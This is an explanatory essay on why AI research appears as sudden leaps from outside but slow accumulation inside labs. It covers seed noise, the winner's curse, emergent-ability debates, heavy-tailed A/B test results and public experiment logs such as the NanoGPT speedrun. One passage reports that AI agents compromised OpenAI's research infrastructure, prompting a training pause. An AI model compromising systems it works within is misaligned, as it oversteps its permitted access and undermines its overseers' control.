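# Why AI research looks like sudden leaps from outside and slow accumulation from inside, and what this means for forecasting

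## What researchers do between releases, and what the public sees

AI progress means that artificial intelligence systems can do more over time, and at lower cost. Much of the recent progress comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer changes those numbers step by step to make the model better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Most people learn about a new model from an announcement, which lists things it can do that earlier models could not.

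Between announcements, researchers at these labs run experiments that compare a changed training method, dataset or design with the unchanged version. Many changes help a little, not at all, or by an amount that can't be distinguished from chance. Researchers keep the ones that seem to help and build them into the next model. The same year of work can therefore look like a few leaps from outside and slow accumulation from inside. This matters for forecasting because someone who expects leaps will interpret an announcement differently from someone who expects steady progress.

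### From an idea to a release

Detailed public accounts of this work are rare. One is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post that Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. OpenAI says researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, and catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training. They then integrate the successful ideas into a core training run, the long run that produces the model. Capabilities advance when all these steps succeed together, and a failure at any one of them can hold up the whole process.

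A researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if the training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages. Such an idea need not be new. Goedecke (2025), in *We are in the "gentleman scientist" era of AI research*, cites group-relative policy optimization, a training method that the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model tries the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. Goedecke traces the ideas behind it to a discussion from 1992 and a demonstration from 2016. In his reading, DeepSeek discovered that the old idea works well on large language models.

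The researcher begins with two small models, one trained on the original text and one on the filtered text. Even this takes a lot of work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) is based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, who described writing prototypes, reproducing errors, allocating computing power, checking the logs of running jobs and working out whether a result confirmed the hypothesis. They spent relatively little time coming up with ideas, though projects depended on them. AI agents now do a growing share of the coding and troubleshooting.

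If the filter helps the small model, the team repeats the comparison with larger ones, which cost more and need extra engineering to run across many chips. Then the filter has to work alongside everyone else's changes. Two improvements may overlap. For example, a filter for duplicates and a filter for low-quality pages may throw out many of the same pages, so using both helps less than the sum of their separate gains. Researchers find out what one component contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts that component and leaves the rest alone.

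The changes that survive go into the main training run, which engineers monitor so they can fix problems as they emerge. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an inventory of lab work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes these jobs among more than sixty tasks. Safety testing comes before release, but safety problems can stop the work much earlier. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for deployment.

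On August 7, OpenAI further restricted a new model named Astra after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The delay came from the security of the environment where the training ran, rather than from a failed training idea.

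### Why one experiment settles so little

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different scores. This variation, called seed noise, can easily be larger than the improvement being tested.

Some invented but plausible numbers show the problem. Let the filter truly raise a test score by 0.2 points, and let seed noise have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the researcher trains one model of each kind, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57. The better method will then come out *behind* about 36% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs roughly

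2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 / 0.2)² ≈ 63

runs of each version. A lab can perhaps afford 126 runs of a very small model. It cannot repeat its largest training run even a few times for the sake of one filter. OpenAI names computing power as one of the factors that limit the pace of research, and every repeat uses computing power that could have gone to a new idea.

A model's test results can also vary from one attempt to the next. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do without human help, runs each model six times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

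Even a clear result at small scale may not hold at large scale. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI discusses a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. Switching to the Transformer gave a 6.3-fold saving in computation for training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 26-fold saving for runs thirty times larger. A team that had tested only at the smaller size would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage. Small tests can also lead researchers to overestimate a change. For example, a data filter might help a small model by removing pages too hard for it to learn from, but do nothing for a large model that could have learned from them.

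### What outsiders see

People outside the labs see releases, papers, benchmark scores and demonstrations. OpenAI's *Research* page, a typical record, lists finished work by date. Its entries for early November 2026 include a new test of laboratory skills and an automated system that found and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Such lists seldom include failed runs, abandoned ideas or models that a lab trains but never releases, and labs choose what to publish partly based on the results.

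Even invited outsiders can pass on only part of what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

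The public sometimes learns things first. Goedecke notes that users experimenting informally brought to light that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken. So a release date marks when people could begin to find out what a model does, and the lab may not have known all of it by then.

### Four ways to measure progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. BioBasicsBench, the laboratory test on OpenAI's list, has 100 tasks, so an agent that completed 60 would score 60% under pass-or-fail scoring. Once the best models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, their scores can hardly rise, however much the models improve.

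A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score, so that models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers more than 40 benchmarks, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In data that Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Small gaps mean little because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, but their 90% intervals are about 159 to 165 and 159 to 164, respectively, so the data do not show which is better.

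METR measures AI models by their time horizon. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that relates this length to a model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

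The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance:

gain = computation needed with the old method ÷ computation needed with the new method.

If the filter lets a lab reach the same result in 800 hours of chip time instead of 1,000, the gain is a factor of 1.25. Gains multiply when improvements work independently, so a second improvement worth 1.1 would bring the total to 1.375. But as the Transformer comparison shows, the same improvement can produce different gains at different scales, so a figure means little without the scale at which it was measured.

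### Jumps and changes of pace

The size of a jump depends on how fast things were moving before it. A convenient unit is years of earlier progress:

size of the jump in years = gain over the previous best ÷ previous yearly rate.

A discontinuity is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was a large step but hardly a discontinuity. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it scored 136.64 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the previous best was 130.00. Epoch AI puts the trend for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, so the 6.64-point gain equaled about 1.1 years of progress.

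However, the answer depends on which "previous rate" is used. Epoch AI's 6 points a year comes from a line that includes non-reasoning models released after o1-mini. A forecaster at the time could have seen only the results from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when the best score rose by about 3 points a year. At that rate, the same jump equals 2.2 years of progress.

The rate of progress after a jump matters more than the size of the jump. After a level jump, progress continues at the old rate, so later advances arrive earlier by a fixed amount of time. If an index that rose by 6 points a year makes a level jump of 6 points, it stays 6 points above the old forecast. After a slope change, the old forecast gets worse every year. If the index's rate changes from 6 to 14 points a year, it is 8 points above the old forecast after one year and 24 above after three. Epoch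 AI's fitted lines show both a jump and a change in slope. On the day of o1-mini's release, the line for reasoning models is nearly 5 points above the line for other models, and it rises by 14 points a year from there.

On release day, nobody could have told a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the growth rate, and even a few years of data may not settle the question. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, puts the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If growth fell all the way back to the old rate, the fast years would amount to a one-time jump spread over a longer period.

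### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who compare the inside and outside views of AI research often claim that the underlying progress is smooth, that reporting makes it look jumpy, and that forecasters should therefore extrapolate trends. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The claim that AI progress is smooth covers both capabilities and the research behind them. METR (2026) found a "steady exponential increase" in time horizons and judged the models of 2025 consistent with the historical trend, which supports the claim about capabilities. But either many small improvements or a few large ones could produce such a trend in the best public models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements to see which mattered. In Epoch AI's summary of the results, most of the efficiency gains came from two changes, both of which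 help more at larger scale, though the estimate extrapolates from training runs far smaller than those of frontier labs. Progress can also speed up while remaining smooth, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. METR estimated that models at Anthropic were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. A proper test of smoothness would need scores for both released and unreleased models, and controlled retests of individual improvements.

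To support the claim about reporting, we need to compare what a lab knew at each date with what it had published by then. Public surprise is not enough evidence, because people can be surprised even when reporting is neither delayed nor selective. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that passing the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses like a person, felt out of reach, then suddenly close, then suddenly in the past. OpenAI's staff did not have to wait for an announcement. Steady progress may feel sudden to anyone when it reaches a point that people care about.

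The evidence on whether to extrapolate is the record of past forecasts. Extrapolation can fail even when progress has been smooth, since the slope may change next year. If large advances arrive irregularly but at a stable average rate, a straight line may do well over a decade and badly over six months. Epoch AI calls trend extrapolation the bread and butter of AI forecasting and says that it works surprisingly well, but also that the trends rely on whatever is easy to measure. A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about what it means for actual work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped its capability index in November 2026, yet neither met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees on real tasks from its office.

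## Formal models of how inconclusive experiments add up to visible jumps

A lab can make reliable progress even when it can't tell which of its changes help, as long as it keeps the ones that look good and is right somewhat more often than wrong. Much of the mathematics for this comes from web companies, which run thousands of A/B tests a year, showing two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Like labs running training experiments, these companies have to decide whether to keep a change whose effect may be smaller than the noise.

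### One hundred noisy experiments

Suppose a lab tries 100 changes to its training method. Their true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half help and half hurt. The lab measures each change once, with noise of standard deviation 2, and keeps every change whose measured effect is positive.

Almost none of these experiments is conclusive. To pass a conventional significance test at the 5% level, a change needs a measured effect above 1.96 × 2 = 3.92. The measured effects have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, and so a standard deviation of about 2.24, which means only about 4 of the 100 pass. A change with a true effect of 1 is better than 84% of the lab's ideas, but it would pass just 7% of the time.

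The lab keeps about 50 changes anyway, and roughly 35% of them do harm. The total true gain still averages about 18 units, with a standard deviation of about 7, and is negative less than 1% of the time. The lab can therefore be almost sure that the changes help overall while being unsure about nearly every one of them.

The final comparison also gives a clear result after a year of inconclusive experiments. If the lab tests a model with all the kept changes against the baseline, with the same noise of 2, the difference of 18 units is nine times the noise.

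A stricter lab that kept only the four or so changes that passed the significance test would do worse, with a true gain of about 4 units, a loss of 78%. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) similarly found, in a simulation based on tests at Netflix, that the 5% rule could lose nearly 80% of the available gain.

More precise experiments don't necessarily help either. If the lab used the same computing power to test 25 changes four times each, it would halve the noise but gain about 7 units instead of 18, because it would have tried fewer ideas. Sudijono and colleagues recommend many more and smaller tests, as long as testing and adopting an idea takes few resources. So a high share of inconclusive experiments may be a sign that a lab is using its computing power well.

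### Why the measured gains are five times too large

If the lab adds up the measured gains of the changes it kept, it gets about 89 units, though the true total is 18. To see why, write each result as

measured result = true effect + noise.

Both parts follow normal distributions with mean 0, so the best estimate of the true effect is the measured result multiplied by a constant. That constant is the covariance of the true effect and the measured result, divided by the variance of the measured result. The noise has nothing to do with the true effect, so the covariance is simply the variance of the true effects:

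shrinkage factor = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of noise) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1/5.

A change that measures +3 has an expected true effect of only +0.6, one fifth as much. If we count negative values as zero, a normal variable with mean 0 contributes 0.399 times its standard deviation on average. The measured total is therefore 100 × 2.24 × 0.399 ≈ 89, and the expected true total is one fifth of that, about 18.

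The other 71 units are luck. Noise averages out over all 100 changes but not over the 50 that the lab kept, since good luck is one reason a change measures positive. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that it gets worse as selection gets stricter and as the true effect gets smaller relative to the noise. In the example, a change with a true effect of 1 that passes the significance test measures 4.8 on average. A stricter test would let through fewer useless changes but exaggerate the effects of those that pass even more.

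Companies run into this problem when they add up a year of successes. An Amazon paper, *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), shows that the usual estimates can greatly overstate what a product group has achieved, and so distort how the company divides its resources.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the term has more than one definition. If the lab picks only the change with the highest measurement out of the 100, that change will measure about 5.6 while its true effect averages 1.1, so the measurement overstates it by 4.5 units. The best change available has a true effect of about 2.5, which the winning measurement overstates by 3.1. Predicting what the chosen change will do in the next model requires the larger correction.

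Dividing by five is enough only if each experiment tests a different idea. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, Meta, 2026) contrasts this with a company that tests one change many times and estimates its effect from the successful tests alone. For example, if the lab tests a useless change ten times, the best result will average about 3.1. One fifth of that is about 0.6, still too high because the true effect is zero.

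### What the example assumes

The total of 18 units is right if gains add, meaning that each change helps as much alongside the others as it does alone. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) also assume this in *A/B Testing* and call it a simplification. Mudd and colleagues note that effects actually multiply, but adding them is a good approximation when they are small. If one unit is 1%, the 50 kept changes would compound to about 19.5% instead of 18%.

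Overlap between changes could matter far more, and only controlled retests can measure it. In the extreme case where the lab can use just one of its 100 changes, the expected gain falls from 18 units to 1.1.

The example also assumes that the average idea does no harm. This roughly fits mature web products. Sudijono and colleagues found that the effects in three Netflix programs centered near zero, and Azevedo and colleagues estimated a slightly negative average for Microsoft's Bing search engine. But if the average true effect were −0.5 and the lab still kept every change that measured positive, its measured gains would add up to 66 units while the model got worse by 3 units. The lab could still gain about 3 units by keeping only changes that measure above 2.

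Every change a lab keeps also makes its system more complicated, a burden the example leaves out. For one Netflix program, Sudijono and colleagues calculated that the burden would have to be roughly a year of work by several engineers or data scientists per idea to justify the conventional 5% rule. That is realistic for some ideas but not for others.

### How steady gains become visible steps

Many useful tasks consist of a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the steps succeed independently of one another, then

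chance of finishing the task = (per-step reliability)^(number of steps).

| Per-step reliability | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% |

Suppose per-step reliability rises by one percentage point a year. Over the first five years, from 90% to 95%, success on the 50-step task rises by only 7 points. In the year from 98% to 99%, it rises by 24 points. The early progress is also easy to miss altogether, because a model with 90% reliability would score zero about 60% of the time on a test with 100 such tasks.

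The curve is steep but continuous. If the failure rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, success on the 50-step task goes from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% in successive years. Someone who tests a new model every month will see a climb, while someone who tests one every two years will see 0.5%, then 28%, then 73%.

Real steps aren't independent. An agent that misreads its assignment may fail at all of them, and an agent that checks its own work can recover from some errors. If an agent with 90% reliability per step learned to catch and repair half of its errors, its success rate on a 50-step task would rise from 0.5% to 7.7%, even though it made as many mistakes as before.

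Some systems do nothing useful until their last necessary component works. Suppose an agent needs ten components, each of which becomes ready at a random time within the same ten years. After five years, about half of the components work, but the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024. After nine years, that chance is 35%. People outside the lab would see nothing for most of the decade and then see a working agent.

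They might also give too much credit to the last component added. An ablation won't correct this mistake, because removing *any* of the ten components breaks the agent, so each one seems responsible for all of its performance.

Even researchers may not know which component is missing. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that Google's PaLM later beat chance without the major design changes they had suggested. PaLM was trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so the missing component seems to have been scale.

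Batching releases produces steps in a simpler way. Suppose a lab improves its models by a steady 1.5 units a month. If it releases a model every month, the public sees twelve small steps a year, but if it releases one a year, the public sees a single step of 18 units. That step is a year of progress at the usual rate. Irregular releases can mislead people more. If the next release comes after 18 months, the step is 27 units, which looks like a 50% acceleration to anyone who compares it with the previous step and ignores the longer gap.

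A list of records can rise even when nothing is improving. Suppose a lab tests 100 equally good models whose scores differ only by noise. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

About three of these records come in the first ten tests. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the final record will be about 5 units above the models' true level. A lab gets a similar boost when it privately tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score. Records become rarer as the tests go on if the models aren't improving, but keep coming if they improve steadily.

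A record score set by luck can also hide real progress. If a model scores three points above its true level, and later models score at their true levels, which rise by one point a quarter, progress will seem to stop for the next three quarters.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A dispute about "emergent abilities" centered on the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Wei and colleagues used this term for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more scored much higher. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped in the same way at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

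*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rules had produced the jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. As models grow, their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, falls smoothly, so their chance of getting a given token right rises smoothly. But if a test gives credit only when every token in an answer is right, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens, as in the 50-step task.

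Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on multiplication and addition problems with the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. Under all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match. The other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigned the right option the highest probability, so a model got no credit for raising that probability from 20% to 30% if another option was still ahead.

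Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and found that the loss improved on six tasks while the scores stayed near chance. But they considered scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where a model only has to choose among given answers. The loss also didn't show at what scale a score would rise sharply.

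Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the "mirage" paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues compared models by their loss rather than their size and found that, on certain tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss fell below a particular level. This threshold remained even with continuous scoring.

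Besides the jumps that a harsh scoring rule can create, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a discontinuity across training runs. When researchers repeat a run with different random starting points, the results can form two separate groups. Suppose an ability appears in 10% of runs at one model size, 50% at a larger size and 90% at a still larger one. The average score rises gradually even though each model either has the ability or lacks it, so averaging can hide a jump.

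Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), a team that included all three "mirage" researchers, provide some of the strongest evidence that prediction remains hard. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, correlated closely with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed options, as a multiple-choice test does, the share of questions with a close correlation fell to about 40%.

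Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong option 25%, it answers correctly. If further training raises these to 35% and 40%, it answers incorrectly, even though the right option's probability has risen. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities. Continuous scoring did not solve this problem, although it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the earlier paper.

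*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a strong case that scoring explains most of the original examples, since they removed jumps by rescoring the same answers. But a smooth curve under a better scoring rule does not mean anyone could have predicted when a model would become useful.

### Smooth progress toward an unknown threshold

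Even a smooth trend is of limited use to a forecaster who doesn't know where the useful threshold lies. Let the failure rate per step again start at 10% and halve every year. A 50-step task reaches 50% success when the failure rate falls to 1.4%, after 2.9 years. A 200-step task needs a failure rate of 0.35%, which takes 4.9 years. A forecaster who knows the trend exactly but misjudges the task's length by a factor of four will be wrong by two years. If the failure rate halves only every three years, the same mistake leads to an error of six years.

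The threshold also depends on what people will accept. A programmer who reviews all of an agent's work may be happy with one that succeeds half the time. A company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised may need 95%. On a 50-step task, 95% requires a failure rate of 0.1% per step, which is almost four halvings below the rate needed for 50%. A forecaster can't learn from testing the model which standard its users will apply.

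A loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues describe has a similar limitation, because researchers can locate it only after some model has crossed it. After that it may be quite useful, because a lab that can predict its next model's loss can also predict whether that model will pass the threshold.

A smooth measure can also stop people from reading too much into a jump. Suppose an agent's success on the 50-step task leaps from 28% to 53% in a year. If the failure rate per step halved that year, as it did the year before, the leap gives no reason to expect faster progress. Even if the leap surprised the forecaster, the old trend is still the best guide to the next year.

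### When a few ideas supply most of the gain

In the example of 100 experiments, the two changes with the best measured results account for only about 12% of the true gain. In a rival model, a few ideas account for most of it. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines whether most gains from innovation come from typical ideas or from rare, unpredictable successes.

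The rival model uses a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. In a standard version, the probability that an effect is larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α) for large *x*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and occasional huge results keep changing any estimate of how much the effects vary.

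In their 2018 paper, Azevedo and colleagues fitted such a model to about 1,500 experiments on Bing. They estimated α at 1.15 for their main measure, how often users found what they were looking for. The largest measured gain was 1.525%, about 24 times the standard deviation of all the results. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a commentary on this research, quotes the finding that the top 2% of ideas supplied 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

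That is far from 12%, but it may not carry over to AI training. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to newer products or very different settings. Their estimates also varied by measure within Bing. For two measures of long-term user engagement, they estimated α at about 4, which implies a much thinner tail, though noise makes effects on those measures hard to detect.

The two models can produce totals so similar that a manager who saw nothing else would hardly notice the difference. If 98 of the 100 changes in the example instead do nothing and the other two each have a true effect of 9, then with the same noise and rule the lab keeps about 51 changes, and about 4 pass the significance test. The true gain is 18 units and the measured gain is about 96.

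Progress over the next year is less predictable, however. If each idea has a 2% chance of being one of the big ones, a lab that tries 100 ideas a year will find none in about 13% of years. Its yearly gain has a standard deviation of about 13 units, compared with 7 in the original example.

A forecaster should also shrink a spectacular result less than the normal model does. The normal model divides every measurement by five. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains that with heavy tails it is better to shrink small results even more and leave the largest almost alone. The method of Mudd and colleagues does this. With the noise and spread of the original example, it would shrink a measurement of +1 to about 0.1, but a measurement of +10 only to 8.6. The normal model would shrink them to 0.2 and 2.

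### What data would tell the models apart

The most useful evidence would be a complete log of a lab's experiments, including the failures, with the measured effect and noise level of each. Published results are a poor substitute. van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical publications and found a striking shortage of effects near zero. In a set of 732 results they had gathered in a way meant to avoid selective reporting, small effects were the most common.

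The lab would then need to repeat its experiments, which it could do by running each comparison again from new random starting points. This is similar to a method described by Azevedo and colleagues (2019), which randomly splits each A/B test in two and uses one half to predict the other. In the original example, the second measurement would average 1/5 of the first at every size, so changes that first measured +5 would average +1. In the version with two big ideas, changes that first measured +3 would average almost zero the second time, while those that first measured +9 would stay close to +9.

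Ablations on the finished model would also help. If gains add and the normal model is right, removing the two changes that measured best should eliminate about 12% of the total gain. If two big ideas produced the whole gain, the same ablation should eliminate nearly all of it.

All of this takes a lot of data because the models differ most in their rarest results, and a log of 100 experiments has only two results in its top 2%. Azevedo and colleagues plotted the 200 largest effects on each measure but calculated the slope of the tail from only the top 30, and warned that this made their estimate sensitive to outliers.

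Errors can also produce results that look like big ideas. Bing's engineers found that a faulty experiment could produce a large false effect, for example if one version of a page loaded more slowly for reasons unrelated to the change. In AI research, test questions that leak into the training data could do the same. Repeating the run with the same data would repeat the error, so another team would have to rebuild the experiment independently to catch it.

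Finally, the lab should write down what it expects from each idea before testing it. A log that mixes 95 minor adjustments with five bold redesigns can look heavy-tailed even if each group follows its own normal curve. In that case, a forecaster who knew when the lab was testing a redesign would be less surprised by the large gains.

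## What experiment logs and observation inside labs show

No frontier lab has published a complete log of its experiments, though DeepSeek has described a few approaches that failed. Some small open projects come closer by recording the runs that didn't help as well as those that did. Readers can then work out how many changes were tried, how many were kept, and how much the kept changes gained in total.

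### Autoresearch: 700 experiments in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent run training experiments unattended. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. The blog Garry's List puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

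Fortune (2026) reported that in one session the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that sped up training, a success rate of just under 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model. The time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from about 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. If the changes contributed equally, each cut the time by about 0.6%.

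The test on the larger model matters because luck alone can produce a string of records, as it did among the 100 equally good models. Seed noise would have produced about six apparent improvements even if all 700 edits had done nothing, so some of the 20 changes may be useless. But luck is much less likely to explain an 11% saving on a different model, which makes the combined gain more certain than the gain from any one change.

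The share of changes the agent keeps can vary a lot. Garry's List describes another autoresearch run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, or 18%. A run on poorly tuned code can collect easy gains that are gone after hundreds of experiments. The 3% and the 18% are therefore not estimates of a single underlying success rate for ideas in AI research.

The five-minute limit also affects which changes help. One of the 15 halved the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. Batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update to its parameters, so smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. A frontier lab whose training run lasts months isn't short of updates in the same way, so it might gain nothing from this change.

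### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Whoever beats the record submits the new code, so the public can see what changed each time. METR (2026) examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record cut the previous time by about 4%.

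METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, together produced a roughly 21-fold speedup. One record achieved a 30% speedup by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library. Since speedups multiply, the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

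A speedrun record measures what an idea saves on one small model, so the deeper ideas may have mattered more outside the competition than their records indicate. The third record, for example, introduced Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. The developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

Much of the 31-fold speedup came from catching up with published research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contributors imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. Nearly all of the first 20 records used imported or adapted ideas, while a third of the later ones used new ideas. The speedrun's early pace is a poor guide to how fast a frontier lab can progress, since a lab that already uses the best published methods has less to import.

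Progress was also uneven. The forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds over the next three months. By then contributors had applied a long list of known methods, and many of the improvements behind this drop had appeared only in the project's code.

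The list of records doesn't show what happened during the plateau. Contributors might have lost interest or tried hundreds of ideas that failed. METR warns that the list includes only the ideas that worked, so it shows 77 successes but not the number of attempts. Although all the code behind these records is public, outsiders have the same problem here as with a frontier lab's releases.

METR counted four records in the competition that human contributors set jointly with AI agents. None was based on a deep idea, but METR considered four too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. Anyone who tested a change to that setting in that time would have wrongly concluded that it made no difference.

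Wang (2026) reported in June 2026 that Recursive, a group working on AI that improves AI, had lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. This 3% gain was close to the average for earlier records and brought the total speedup since May 2024 to about 35-fold.

### Ten thousand runs by two AI agents

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a much fuller account of failure. For two weeks, the company let two AI agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, work on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible and only the optimizer and related settings may change. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours of chip time, and Prime Intellect published the logs and the agents' notes.

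The best human result was 2,990 steps. Claude reached 2,930, 2% fewer, and Codex reached 2,950. The 10,000 runs tested fewer than 10,000 ideas, because many tried the same method with slightly different settings. Others repeated a promising setup from new random starting points, since the speedrun's rules require a result to be clearly better than noise. One candidate record was based on 31 runs.

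Some of the changes the agents had kept were making the model worse. The agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing them, so Prime Intellect had them run ablations. An especially thorough round on Claude's best setup, which also readjusted some settings, saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's final lead over the human record. Only about 5% of all runs went to this kind of pruning.

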